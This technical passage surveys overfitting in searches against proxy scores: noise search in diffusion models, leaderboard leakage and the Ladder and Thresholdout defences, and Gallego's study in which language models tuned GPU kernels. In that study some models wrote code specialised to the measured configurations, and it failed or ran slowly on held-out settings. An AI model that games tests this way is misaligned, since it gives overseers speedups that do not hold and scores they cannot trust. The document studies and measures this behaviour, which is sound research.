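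Adding noise without rescaling causes the opposite problem. If each mutation adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the norm grows to about 176 after ten rounds. A safe mutation shrinks the parent n before adding the new noise e:

child = √(1 − b²) · n + b · e.

The variances of the two parts, 1 − b² and b², add up to 1, so if n is an ordinary Gaussian draw, the child is too. With b = 0.3, the child has a correlation of 0.95 with its parent and lies about 39 units from it, while two independent draws are about 181 units apart. Without selection, the correlation with the original tensor falls to about one half after 15 mutations.

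This guarantee covers mutation but not selection. Parents selected for their scores are no longer ordinary draws, and their children inherit some of what made them score well. A tensor can also have a typical norm without resembling noise. For example, a tensor of 16,384 ones has a norm of exactly 128, about the same as random noise of that size.

Crossover can also preserve the Gaussian distribution. Jajal and colleagues prove that if a child takes each number at random from one of two independent standard Gaussian parents, the child is also standard Gaussian. A search can instead keep the original tensor fixed and look for a good rotation of it, because rotations don't change the norm.

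The cross-entropy refit keeps new draws at the right norm as a side effect of fitting both the mean and the variance of each coordinate. Together, these reproduce the coordinate's average square in the elite set, which is about 1. With ten elite tensors, the fitted mean has a norm of only about 40 after the first round, but draws around it still have norms of about 128. If the variance were held at 1 while the mean moved, the candidates' norms would grow.

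The number of dimensions is a bigger obstacle. A mean and a spread for every coordinate add up to 32,768 parameters, so De Boer and colleagues' rule of five to ten candidates per parameter would require at least 160,000 images per round. The full covariance matrix of CMA-ES would have 134 million separate entries.

### Evolutionary search at equal budgets

Jajal and colleagues tested two strategies, SNES and PGPE, that adapt a mean and a spread for each coordinate instead of a full covariance matrix. When the searches started with mean 0 and spread 1, their samples soon left the Gaussian shell and the images deteriorated. Jajal and colleagues therefore started each search at one random noise tensor with a small spread around it, so the searches were local at first.

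They also tested CoSyNE, a genetic algorithm that starts from a population of independent noises. Each search ran for 15 rounds of 16 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The prompts came from DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts that test things like counting and unusual combinations of objects. The table gives the average score of the best image for each prompt:

| Search | ImageReward (higher is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) | JPEG size in kB (lower is better) |
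|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.41 | 37.1 | 66.9 |
| Zero-order | 1.46 | 37.6 | 53.3 |
| CoSyNE | 1.61 | 38.8 | 39.5 |
| SNES | 1.39 | 38.1 | 71.3 |
| PGPE | 1.26 | 37.1 | 88.3 |

ImageReward predicts human preferences, and CLIP scores measure how well an image matches its prompt. The genetic algorithm did best in all three comparisons. The strategies that adapt a Gaussian did no better than random search on ImageReward within this budget, although they improved in longer runs. CoSyNE's advantage also depends on the model. On a version of PixArt-α that needs only a few denoising steps, its ImageReward score was only 1.69, compared with 1.67 for random search.

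Each column reports the score that a separate search optimised, so these results measure how well the methods maximise a proxy score, not whether the images are better. When PGPE searched over rotations, it cut the average JPEG size to 18.3 kB. Jajal and colleagues inspected the images and found that many were plain or almost a single colour and ignored the prompt. Rotation alone can't move the noise off the Gaussian shell, so if the search used no additional shift, the model produced these images from noise with a typical norm.

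Selection also reduced variety within a run. Scores within CoSyNE's populations varied widely at first but soon became nearly uniform, and the images for a prompt looked alike. SNES kept a moderate spread throughout.

*Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvoSearch, which uses the Gaussian-preserving mutation with b = 0.3. EvoSearch first generates and scores a large set of independent noises. It then chooses each parent by drawing a few candidates at random and taking the best one. It mutates most of the parents but carries over a few top scorers unchanged. Later rounds mutate partly denoised images instead of starting noise, which saves computation because the search doesn't repeat the early denoising steps.

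He and colleagues argue that neighbouring noises produce images of similar quality, and illustrate this with a two-dimensional map of noise tensors coloured by score. If the plotted noises are independent draws, the map is weak evidence, because such draws are all about 181 units apart and have no close neighbours. The success of the search is better evidence. With the same number of network evaluations, EvoSearch got higher scores than best-of-n on both image models they tested. On FLUX.1-dev, best-of-n levelled off after about 10,000 evaluations, or 200 images, while EvoSearch kept improving. The independent first round also matters, since performance fell noticeably when He and colleagues moved much of the budget from that round to later ones.

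They also report that EvoSearch beat best-of-n by 32.8% and 23.6% on two video models. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score, VideoReward, can be negative. In one of their comparisons, the larger model scores −1.24 and the smaller model with EvoSearch scores −0.15.

### FLUX.1-dev results for three judges

Ma and colleagues ran all three searches on DrawBench with the same budget of 2,880 network evaluations per prompt. They searched against one judge at a time and scored the resulting images with the others. Besides CLIPScore and ImageReward, they used an aesthetic predictor, which rates an image's visual appeal without seeing the prompt. They also had the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash grade the images for accuracy, originality, visual quality, consistency and emotional effect.

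| Judge used in the search | Search | Language-model grade | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 84.29 | 5.79 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Aesthetic | Random | 86.04 | 6.38 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Aesthetic | Zero-order | 85.90 | 6.33 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Aesthetic | Paths | 85.86 | 6.31 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| CLIPScore | Random | 86.15 | 5.68 | 1.22 | 0.82 |
| CLIPScore | Zero-order | 85.48 | 5.72 | 1.16 | 0.81 |
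| CLIPScore | Paths | 85.45 | 5.71 | 1.14 | 0.81 |
| ImageReward | Random | 87.09 | 5.81 | 1.58 | 0.74 |
| ImageReward | Zero-order | 86.22 | 5.79 | 1.50 | 0.73 |
| ImageReward | Paths | 86.33 | 5.76 | 1.49 | 0.74 |

Random search for a high aesthetic score raised that score from 5.79 to 6.38 but lowered CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.69. Searching for a high CLIPScore raised CLIPScore but lowered the aesthetic score. We would expect this because each judge measures only part of the task. An image can become prettier while leaving out something in the prompt, and the aesthetic predictor cannot detect the omission.

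The overall grade still rose by 1.75 points in the aesthetic search, so a lower CLIPScore doesn't mean that the images got worse overall. Ma and colleagues point out that the search never changes the diffusion model, so each selected image is one that the model could have produced anyway. With 96 independent draws, selection can make an image at most 96 times as likely, and the KL divergence from the model's original distribution is at most 3.6 nats.

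In another FLUX.1-dev experiment, which combined the three judges and searched 64 images per prompt, the language-model grade rose by 7.8 points for originality and 5.4 for emotional effect, but by only 0.6 for visual quality, and it did not change for consistency. Much of the overall gain may therefore reflect the grader's preferences rather than true quality.

The harm from the aesthetic judge is clearer on T2I-CompBench, which checks whether objects have the right colours, textures and positions. In this test, Ma and colleagues used random search with a budget of 64 images for each noise it selected:

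| Test | No search | Search with the aesthetic judge | Search with ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.7692 | 0.7618 | 0.8303 |
| Shape | 0.5187 | 0.5119 | 0.6274 |
| Texture | 0.6287 | 0.5826 | 0.7364 |
| Spatial relations | 0.2429 | 0.2593 | 0.3151 |
| Counting | 0.6167 | 0.6159 | 0.6789 |
| Complex prompts | 0.3600 | 0.3472 | 0.3810 |

The aesthetic search lowered five of the six scores, texture most of all, while the search with ImageReward raised all six. Both used the same search method, so the difference came from the choice of judge.

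### Does random search overfit faster?

Ma and colleagues expected random search to overfit to the judge faster than local search. "Faster" can mean different things here:

- **Per judge call.** With the same budget, random search produces more overfitting.
- **Per unit of proxy gain.** When both searches have reached the same proxy score, random search has the lower true quality.
- **Per unit of distance moved.** Random search overfits more for each step away from its starting noise, or for each nat of KL divergence from the original generator.

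A local search could overfit less per judge call simply because it makes slower progress, just as random search would if stopped early. Showing that local search finds better images requires comparing the two methods at equal proxy scores.

The main evidence for the claim comes from ImageNet, where the model makes pictures of a given class and the judge is an image classifier. As random search considered more candidates, the images became more recognisable, but FID, a measure of distance from real images, eventually got worse. Ma and colleagues traced this to a loss of variety. *Precision*, roughly the share of generated images that look real, rose, while *recall*, the share of real variety that the generated images cover, fell. The local searches reduced the problem somewhat, but FID still rose in zero-order search with large steps after about 1,000 evaluations, or 20 drafts.

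This is a failure of the judge, which scores one image at a time and so can't detect that the images in a set look alike. But the rising precision suggests the individual images didn't get worse. DrawBench uses one image per prompt, so it doesn't measure this loss of variety.

A simple model shows how local search can preserve variety without improving the average image. Suppose the score is one of the 16,384 coordinates, so it starts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Random search scores 96 tensors. Zero-order search runs for 48 rounds. In each round, it makes two Gaussian-preserving mutations of the current pivot and always moves to the better one. It returns the last pivot.

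| Search | Average final score | Standard deviation between runs | Distance from the first noise drawn | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.5 | 0.43 | 181 | 3.6 |
| Zero-order, b = 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.94 | 84 | 2.9 |
| Zero-order, b = 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.83 | 171 | 5.4 |

With b = 0.1, local search reaches almost the same average score as random search, but its results vary more than twice as much between runs. This is because each local search run starts from a different point and moves a similar amount, whereas random search always picks a tensor from the top of the range. If the judge's error grew in proportion to this coordinate, the average overestimate would be almost the same for both methods.

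The step size can also decide which method gets the higher score. With b = 0.3, local search overtakes random search but moves further from the original generator. Real scores don't rise steadily along one coordinate, so the model can't predict which method will score higher in practice.

In Ma and colleagues' DrawBench results, random search scored higher than both local searches on every judge it optimised. They attribute this to faster convergence on the judge's bias. But the language-model grader, which didn't guide these searches, also graded random search highest in every case. If random search had mainly been exploiting the judges, its advantage should have disappeared under an independent grader, unless that grader shares the judges' biases.

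Dividing each gain in the grade by the corresponding gain in proxy score gives a rough comparison of the methods. For the aesthetic judge, the grade rose by about 3.0 points per unit of proxy score with all three methods. For ImageReward, it rose by 4.6 points per unit with random search, 3.6 with zero-order search and 3.9 with search over paths. Random search also had the highest ratio for CLIPScore, at 1.7 points per 0.1, compared with 1.2 for both local methods.

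These ratios don't compare the methods at equal proxy scores, but such a comparison would probably favour random search even more. If returns diminish as a search continues, stopping random search early enough to match the local methods' scores would raise its ratio further. One result favours zero-order search. When CLIPScore was the judge, it lowered the aesthetic score by 0.07, while random search lowered it by 0.11 for almost the same CLIPScore. Ma and colleagues report averages over 200 prompts without error bars, so small differences could be chance.

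Distance comparisons depend heavily on the measure. Random search usually returns noise about 181 units from its first draw, but that noise is still one of a modest number of ordinary draws. A local search can stay much closer to its starting noise and still reach a point that independent sampling would almost never produce. Ma and colleagues don't report overfitting per unit of either distance or divergence.

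### Later tests of the claim

*Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation* (Horstmann, Clouser and Khezeli, 2025) repeats the claim that zero-order search reduces exploitation of the judge. Its experiments used FLUX.1-dev to generate infrared street scenes and a judge trained to distinguish real infrared images from ordinary greyscale ones. With a budget of 12 images per prompt, random search raised the judge's score from 0.119 to 0.601, and zero-order search to 0.421. FID improved from 74.58 to 66.74 with random search and to 69.15 with zero-order search.

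Random search therefore did better on both measures, and neither method showed overfitting. FID fell by about 18 points per unit of judge score with zero-order search and 16 with random search. That small difference comes from a single budget, and zero-order search could have the better ratio just because it stopped at a lower score.

*Inference-time Scaling for Diffusion-based Audio Super-resolution* (Jin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also repeats the claim, but its data provide a better test. The model restores the high frequencies missing from a recording. Both searches considered 120 candidates, and neither used the original recording. Jin and colleagues then measured the distance between each result's spectrogram and that of the original, so lower values are better.

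When the input kept frequencies up to 8 kHz, zero-order search came closer to the original in seven of ten combinations of judge and audio type, tied in two and lost one. When the input kept only those up to 4 kHz, each method won five. The clearest case of overfitting was in sound effects at 8 kHz, with a judge that compares the audio with a text description:

| Search | Judge's score | Distance from the original |
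|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 2.49 |
| Random | 0.522 | 2.53 |
| Zero-order | 0.471 | 2.43 |

With the same number of judge calls, random search made the recording slightly less faithful than no search, while zero-order search made it more faithful. This supports the claim when the two methods use equal numbers of judge calls. But random search also raised the proxy score twice as much. Stopping it at 0.471 might have given the same fidelity as zero-order search, but Jin and colleagues didn't test this.

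The speech results show how overfitting develops in random search. Beyond about 8 to 16 candidates, searching for pleasant sound or a closer match to the speaker's voice improved word accuracy less and less, or even reduced it. There is no such curve for zero-order search. Jin and colleagues also measured how much the candidates' spectrograms varied within each search. The spread was 0.761 for zero-order search and 0.898 for random search, so zero-order search, though local, still covered a fairly wide range of outputs.

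He and colleagues' video experiments provide stronger evidence that an adaptive search can overfit less than best-of-n. They guided the searches with VideoReward and then measured six qualities that the searches had not optimised, such as realistic physics and the ability to follow long prompts. The table shows the average over all six:

| Video model | No search | Best-of-n | EvoSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
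| Wan 1.3B | 46.59 | 47.04 | 48.71 |
| HunyuanVideo 13B | 47.58 | 45.86 | 49.48 |

On HunyuanVideo, best-of-n lowered the average while EvoSearch raised it. EvoSearch also reached a higher VideoReward score, so slower progress on the proxy can't explain its better average. Professional annotators preferred EvoSearch's videos to those from best-of-n on visual quality, motion, match to the prompt and overall quality. In a separate test with ten image prompts, EvoSearch's images were about twice as varied as those from best-of-n and had a slightly higher proxy score.

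These results don't isolate the effect of searching locally in the starting noise, because EvoSearch also mutates partly denoised images and keeps a population. Almost two-thirds of EvoSearch's lead on HunyuanVideo comes from the physics score. Some of the differences may also come from very few videos. On the test of whether objects change as the prompt describes, all the reported scores are close to multiples of 1/91, which suggests EvoSearch beat best-of-n by only one video on HunyuanVideo.

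## How repeated scoring leaks a fixed set of test cases

Many of the searches described so far score every candidate on the same test cases, so each score carries information about those cases as well as about the task. Suppose half the clauses in a contract system's real workload come from leases, but 12 of the 20 clauses in its test suite do. A rewritten prompt that handles lease clauses better and all others worse by the same amount leaves average quality on the real workload unchanged but scores higher on the suite. The search therefore keeps it, and the next rewrite starts from a prompt that already suits the suite's excess of lease clauses.

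*Adaptive data analysis* is the study of this problem. Standard statistical guarantees assume that analysts decide what to test before they see any results on the test data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) began the formal study of cases where each choice depends on earlier results. The same group demonstrated the effect in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015). They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random features each and labeled them at random, so there was nothing to learn. They used half of the examples for training and held out the rest. Their simulated analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then classified each example by a vote of the 500 strongest. No classifier can average more than 50% accuracy on new data of this kind, but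 this one scored over 63% on both halves. The held-out half failed as a check because the analyst had already used it to choose the features.

### The effect of a single adaptive step

Very little adaptivity is enough to cause this. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine-learning competitions where participants submit predicted labels and receive a score against hidden ones. The attacker submits many random lists of labels, keeps those that score at least 50%, and builds a final submission from the majority vote of the kept lists at each position. Only this final submission depends on earlier scores.

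With 4,000 hidden labels and 400 random lists, the best single list scores about 52% and the majority vote about 57%, by a normal approximation. Both would score 50% on new labels. The vote scores higher on the hidden labels because it combines a little information from each of about 200 lists, while choosing the best list uses only one fact about those labels. With t lists, the false gain grows with √(log t) for the best list and with √t for the vote.

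### Deriving the leakage bound

Gallego gives a bound on how far this kind of error can go. Suppose a search tests its candidates on N cases drawn at random, and a candidate's score on one case lies in a range of width B. The candidate's *measured score* is its average over the N cases, and its *population score* is the average the same judge would give over all cases of that kind. For a candidate chosen before anyone draws the cases, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the error:

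P(measured score exceeds population score by more than r) ≤ exp(−2Nr²/B²).

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly to later candidates in an adaptive search, because they depend on the cases. But they do so only through the feedback, so if we fix the proposer's random choices in advance, the feedback so far determines the next candidate. With one bit of feedback per round (accepted or rejected), there is one possible first candidate, two possible second candidates, four possible third candidates, and so on. Ten rounds allow 1,023 possible candidates, or 1,024 with the starting program. We could in principle list them all before drawing the cases, so the inequality applies to each one.

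In general, k bits of feedback allow at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ candidates. The chance that at least one of them is overrated by more than r is at most the sum of the individual chances. Setting this sum equal to a tolerated failure probability β gives

2ᵏ⁺¹ · exp(−2Nr²/B²) = β,

and solving for r gives the bound:

r = B √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N)).

With probability at least 1 − β, no candidate in the run has a measured score more than r above its population score. The bound holds even if the proposer tries to exploit the test cases.

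Gallego's example uses ten one-bit comparisons on three test cases at 95% confidence. (k + 1) ln 2 is 7.62 and ln(1/0.05) is 3.00. Their sum divided by 6 is 1.77, so the margin r is the square root of that, or 1.33B. A score can't be wrong by more than its whole range, so this margin rules out no possible error. Reducing it to 0.1B takes about 530 cases.

Independent sampling needs fewer cases for the same guarantee. Its candidates don't depend on the scores, so t samples require a list of only t candidates instead of 2ᵗ. The table shows how many test cases would certify a margin of 0.1B at 95% confidence:

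| Candidates scored | Independent sampling | Adaptive search, one bit per round | Adaptive search, three 64-bit numbers per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 265 | 530 | 67,000 |
| 100 | 380 | 3,650 | 666,000 |
| 1,000 | 495 | 35,000 | 6,650,000 |

The last column matches the feedback in Gallego's kernel searches, which was a speed for each of three configurations. The column overstates the leak because most of the digits in a 64-bit timing are noise. Even if only ten bits of each number mattered, ten rounds would require more than 10,000 cases.

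These numbers of cases guarantee a small error against any proposer, including one built to exploit the test set. An ordinary search may overfit much less, so a bound too loose to guarantee anything isn't evidence of overfitting. The guarantee compares two averages from the same judge, so it doesn't cover the judge's systematic errors. It also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases that matter. Finally, it accounts only for what the proposer learns from feedback, so it fails if the proposer also knows the test cases from its instructions or training data.

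### An attack that nearly reaches the bound

Gallego also proves a lower bound, which shows that the growth with √(k/N) is real when candidates can behave differently on recognisable cases. The proof assumes that the cases fall into m equally common groups that a candidate can tell apart. It also assumes that for any choice of groups, some candidate scores σ higher than a reference program on some of them, σ lower on others and the same on the rest. The attack then has three steps:

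1. Divide the groups into pairs.
2. For each pair, compare the reference program with a candidate that gains σ on one group and loses σ on the other. The verdict reveals which group has more test cases.
3. Build a final candidate that gains σ on the larger group of every pair and loses σ on the smaller.

The groups are equally common in the population, so the gains and losses cancel and the final candidate is no better than the reference. On the test cases, it scores at least (σ/8)√(m/N) higher than the reference on average if m is at most N/4.

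With 48 cases in 12 groups, the attack takes six comparisons. If σ is half the score range, the theorem guarantees a false gain of about 3 points on a 100-point scale, and Gallego's simulations give 14. For the same six bits and 48 cases, the upper bound is 29 points at 95% confidence. The attack's simulated gain is about half the upper bound, and both grow in proportion to √(k/N).

The attack compares every candidate with the same reference, whereas an ordinary (1+1) loop compares each one with an incumbent that may change. Gallego points out that this difference matters little in practice, because a system that reports scores reveals the result of every such comparison.

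Some kinds of candidate cannot meet the assumption, but programs usually can, because they can read the size of their input and run different code for different sizes. This works well only if the search can name the likely values. Suppose a candidate treats up to L named values specially, and no single value has a probability above μ. Gallego proves that the false gain is at most 2σL√(μ/N). With L = 128 named values, N = 2,048 test cases and 100,000 equally likely sizes, the bound is only 0.018σ.

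A program can avoid this limit by dividing 25,600 equally likely sizes into a few ranges of equal probability and treating each range differently. In Gallego's simulation, this strategy inflated the score more than 40 times as much as naming individual sizes.

### The Ladder

The derivation suggests releasing less feedback as a defence. Blum and Hardt's *Ladder*, a scoring rule for competitions, does this. If a submission beats the previous best by more than a fixed step η, the rule reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

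On a scale from 0 to 1, the best score can improve by η only about 1/η times. A complete record of the feedback therefore needs to list only those few improvements, when they happened and what the new scores were. For t submissions, this takes at most

(1/η + 2) · log₂(4t/η)

bits. With η = 0.1 and 10,000 submissions, the record takes at most 223 bits, compared with 10,000 bits for plain accept-or-reject verdicts. With only 100 submissions, the formula gives 144 bits, which is more than the 100 bits of plain verdicts. The Ladder's guarantee is therefore most useful for long searches.

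Blum and Hardt choose η based on the number of cases n, which keeps the error in the reported best score to at most order (log(tn)/n)^(1/3). The majority-vote attack can make ordinary leaderboard scores wrong by order √(t/n). No method can guarantee an error below order √(log(t)/n), and Blum and Hardt left open whether a better rule could reach that limit.

The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far. Dwork and colleagues cite a proof that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n² adaptively chosen questions about n cases. The Ladder avoids this limit because it doesn't give an estimate for every submission.

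This protection would give a search less information. A rejected candidate's score stays hidden, so the search can't distinguish a candidate that narrowly missed from one that scored far worse, and improvements smaller than η don't count. The (1+1) loop can work with such feedback because it only needs to compare each candidate with the incumbent, but the cross-entropy method can't, since it has to rank a whole round of candidates to form its elite set.

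η is also hard to choose in advance. Blum and Hardt offer a version that requires an improvement of at least one standard error, calculated from the case-by-case differences between the new submission and the previous best. They call this test mainly heuristic because it doesn't correct for repeated testing or for the adaptive choice of submissions. When they ran the majority-vote attack against it with 4,000 labels, its error stayed within the range expected from random lists alone, while the ordinary leaderboard became strongly biased.

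They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-quality competition run by Kaggle, and the rankings hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to a leaderboard, but not that it prevents overfitting in practice.

Blum and Hardt suggest that many analysts follow something like the Ladder without knowing it. If they check only whether their latest attempt scores well above the previous best, they learn little about the test cases. The research agent in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* received only that kind of feedback, which may be why it overfitted so little.

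Running many searches at once weakens the Ladder's protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test cases needed to keep the Ladder's error below ε grows roughly in proportion to M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts a participant controls. Parallel searches that share test cases and results would act like multiple accounts, so ten searches could require about ten times as many cases as one.

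### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' method, *Thresholdout*, lets an analyst use the training cases freely but controls access to the held-out ones. For each candidate, it works as follows:

1. Compute the candidate's average score on the training cases and on the held-out cases.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, return the training average.
3. If they differ by more, return the held-out average with random noise added, and subtract one from a fixed budget.
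4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

A candidate that does equally well on both sets therefore reveals almost nothing about the held-out cases. The noise comes from *differential privacy*, a technique that limits how much any single case can affect the answers. With *n* held-out cases, the number of candidates Thresholdout can check grows exponentially with *n*, as long as the number that overfit the training set grows more slowly than *n*².

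In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting the held-out half and estimated accuracy to within about 0.04 of the truth. In another test, 20 of the features carried real information about the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout.

Its estimates are imprecise, it eventually stops answering, and the search needs a separate training set. The proven guarantee also requires a very large number of held-out cases. For ten candidates, an error of 0.1, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem's constants require about a million. Dwork and colleagues used 10,000 in their experiment, with looser settings than the proof requires.

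Their other method, *SparseValidate*, answers only yes-or-no questions and limits how often the answer can be yes, which keeps the number of possible feedback records small. The same counting applies to a search that must stop after its fifth accepted candidate. In 100 rounds, such a search has about 79 million possible candidates instead of 2¹⁰⁰, so a margin of 0.1B requires about 1,060 test cases instead of 3,650. Rejections add little to the count because a long run of them can occur in only one way.

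### GPU programs tuned to their tests

The GPU kernels in Gallego's experiment could easily detect their test cases, because each kernel has to read parameters such as the input size when it runs, and the feedback named every measured configuration. Ten of the 22 tasks are scientific calculations that *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) introduced earlier, and the other twelve come from cryptography. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each ran one (1+1) search per task, usually for 10 to 15 rounds. In 53 of the 65 completed searches, the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the starting one on the three measured configurations.

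Gallego then ran each final kernel once on a held-out configuration, such as a new input size or a different prime number for the arithmetic. A win failed if the kernel gave wrong results there or was less than 5% faster than the starting kernel. This happened in 16 of the 53 cases:

| Reason for failure | Number | Example | Measured speedup | Held-out speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised to the measured settings | 9 | Fourier transform, GPT-5.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 |
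| Wrong on settings the search never ran | 2 | Random sampling, Opus 4.7 | 10.6 | Wrong results |
| Fitted to the test data's statistics | 3 | Sorting points into buckets, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| Harmless, no room for a speedup | 2 | Wave equation, Opus 4.7 | 1.26 | 1.00 |

GPT-5.5's Fourier transform had separate fast routines for lengths of 32, 64 and 128, the three that the search measured, and used a slow general method for every other length. At the held-out length of 256, this method did about 32 times as much arithmetic per output as the starting kernel.

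A kernel can specialise without any such branch. On a task that multiplies polynomials with binary coefficients, Opus rewrote a shared subroutine to use small lookup tables. The measured configurations used the subroutine a few times per thread, and the kernel ran 2.1 times as fast as before. The held-out configuration used it 15 times per thread, which exhausted the chip's fast registers, and the kernel ran at 0.34 times its original speed. Opus never mentioned the held-out configuration in its recorded reasoning over ten rounds. Checking the code for suspicious conditions would not have revealed this failure.

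Both correctness failures were in code that the measured configurations did not fully test. Opus's sampling kernel had versions for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. With the held-out 24 dimensions, it ran the 32-dimension version and read past the end of the data. In a cryptographic lookup task, Gemini wrote a separate routine for a second type of arithmetic, and one constant of about nine billion was off by 5. The search used only the first type, so the error never affected a score.

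The bucket task was different because its held-out test changed only the distribution of the data. During the search, points were spread evenly across the buckets, and Gemini's kernel relied on this. The held-out data put most points in a few buckets, where the kernel had to process them one after another.

Other models avoided some of these failures on the same tasks. Gemini and GPT-5.5 also wrote special versions of the sampling kernel, but they added general code for other dimensions, and GPT-5.5 included a version for dimension 24. Their kernels ran 17.6 and 18.6 times as fast as the original on the held-out configuration. In the lookup task, GPT-5.5 got the constant right, and its kernel kept a 27-fold speedup. Specialised code is therefore not always a sign of overfitting, but it causes trouble when the search improves the measured cases and neglects the rest.

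Some partial failures count as successes. On the bucket task, Opus's kernel was 8.36 times as fast as the original on the measured data but only 1.18 times as fast on the held-out data. It still passed because it cleared the 5% threshold.

### Removing the disclosed settings

In the first section, four winners passed after the specification disclosed the held-out configuration, and all four contained code written for that configuration. They came from three cryptography tasks. Gallego repeated these tasks with all three models, once with the original specification and once with the disclosure removed.

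When the specification mentioned the held-out configuration, four of the nine winning kernels contained code for it. When the specification no longer mentioned it, all four of these branches disappeared, but a new one appeared in a kernel by GPT-5.5. The model wrote and optimised code for several hash lengths, including the held-out 32 bytes, which is a standard length in published designs, and the kernel passed.

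The overall pass rate hardly changed, with seven of nine kernels passing with the disclosure and eight of nine without it. Gallego draws attention to GPT-5.5 on the Kyber task, which transforms polynomials using arithmetic modulo a prime number. Its held-out speedup fell from 2.31 to 0.68 when the specification stopped naming the held-out prime. But the other two models moved in the opposite direction on the same task:

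| Model | Held-out speedup with disclosure | Held-out speedup without disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Wrong results | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.31 | 0.68 |

Each entry comes from a single search, so differences of this size can evidently arise by chance. The experiment gives good evidence that disclosure led the models to write branches for the held-out configuration, but much weaker evidence that those branches caused GPT-5.5's better result.

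### Noise, grading and the missing baseline

The failure rate of 16 in 53 is rough, because all the searches ran on one type of chip, with one search for each combination of task and model. Gallego repeated three of Opus's searches. One succeeded again, and one again produced a kernel that was slower on the held-out configuration, though for a different reason. In the third, the polynomial task with the lookup tables, Opus found no kernel this time that beat the original, so there was nothing to test on the held-out configuration.

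Timing noise also affects the smaller results. In *Metal-Sci*, the Opus and GPT-5.5 searches on the two-dimensional heat equation both ended with the starting kernel because neither model improved on it. The held-out test still measured speeds of 0.86 and 0.82 times the starting kernel's, apparently from comparing a program with itself. Noise of that size could explain the failure of the two smallest wins, gains of 9% and 13% on a simulation of magnetism. It can't explain the seven failures in which a measured speedup of at least twofold disappeared or the results were wrong.

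A language model, Claude Fable 5, assigned the reasons for failure, and Gallego reviewed them. A second language-model grader, without access to the first grades, assigned the same reason in 15 of 21 cases. It classed two of the three "statistics" kernels as harmless and put two of the nine "specialised" kernels in the "statistics" group. In 18 of 21 cases, the two graders agreed on whether the failure was harmless.

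The study's biggest gap is its lack of an independent-sampling arm. Every search was adaptive, so the results can't show how much of the overfitting came from adaptivity. A model might write special code for common input sizes in its first draft, especially when its instructions say that the score depends on speed across several sizes. Selecting the fastest of ten independent drafts would then favour the same kind of code. A fair comparison would draw as many independent kernels for each task as the search proposed, keep the fastest and run the same held-out test. The results would be most informative if the model were also given the names of the measured configurations for some of the independent drafts, since those names alone may prompt specialisation.

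The leakage theorem doesn't fill this gap. It shows how a proposer could slowly work out the make-up of a random test set from accept-or-reject verdicts. The models in Gallego's experiment didn't need to, because the feedback stated which configurations were measured. Gallego acknowledges that three fixed configurations fall outside the theorem's assumptions and make the exploit easier.

### Scores with no test cases to leak

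Some searches have no sample of test cases. In AlphaEvolve, a language model evolves programs, and code written by the user scores them. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. In many of these, the goal is to find a single object with an extreme property. One of the paper's illustrations is a graph with 50 vertices and as many edges as possible, but no triangles or cycles of length four. The scoring code counts the edges and subtracts a penalty for each forbidden shape.

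This score is computed from the graph itself, so there are no hidden test cases for repeated scoring to leak. If the code is correct, the score stays reliable however many times the search uses it. But a mistake in the code can let the wrong graph score highest. For example, if the penalty for a triangle were smaller than the reward for an extra edge, the highest-scoring graph could contain triangles. Adding test cases would not help, because the score doesn't use any.

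AlphaEvolve usually exposes such a mistake to far more candidates than it makes calls to its language model. The model writes programs that search for a good object. Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and is scored by the best object it finds. Later programs start from the best object so far and try to improve it. A single call can therefore lead to millions of attempted constructions. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the choice of verifier is critical to how well the system performs.

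When the goal is a construction that works for every size n, AlphaEvolve again uses test cases, scoring each program on a range of sizes. A program could fit those sizes without being right in general, much like the kernels. For one such problem, the finite field Kakeya problem, Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve's construction to Deep Think, a reasoning system, which proved it correct and derived a formula for its size. Another system, AlphaProof, then formalised the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Such a proof covers sizes the search never tried, so a construction that worked only on the tested sizes would have no valid proof.

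## Reading overfitting from the course of a search

A held-out test of the final candidate can show that a gain didn't carry over, but it can't show at what stage the search went wrong or which change caused the problem. Finding that out requires a record of the whole search, with an independent measure of quality at several points.

The basic plot shows the proxy score and the independent measure against the progress of the search. It is best known from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023). They trained reward models, which score a language model's outputs, on preferences generated by a fixed "gold" reward model. The trained models served as proxies and the gold model as the measure of quality. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising after the gold score had begun to fall.

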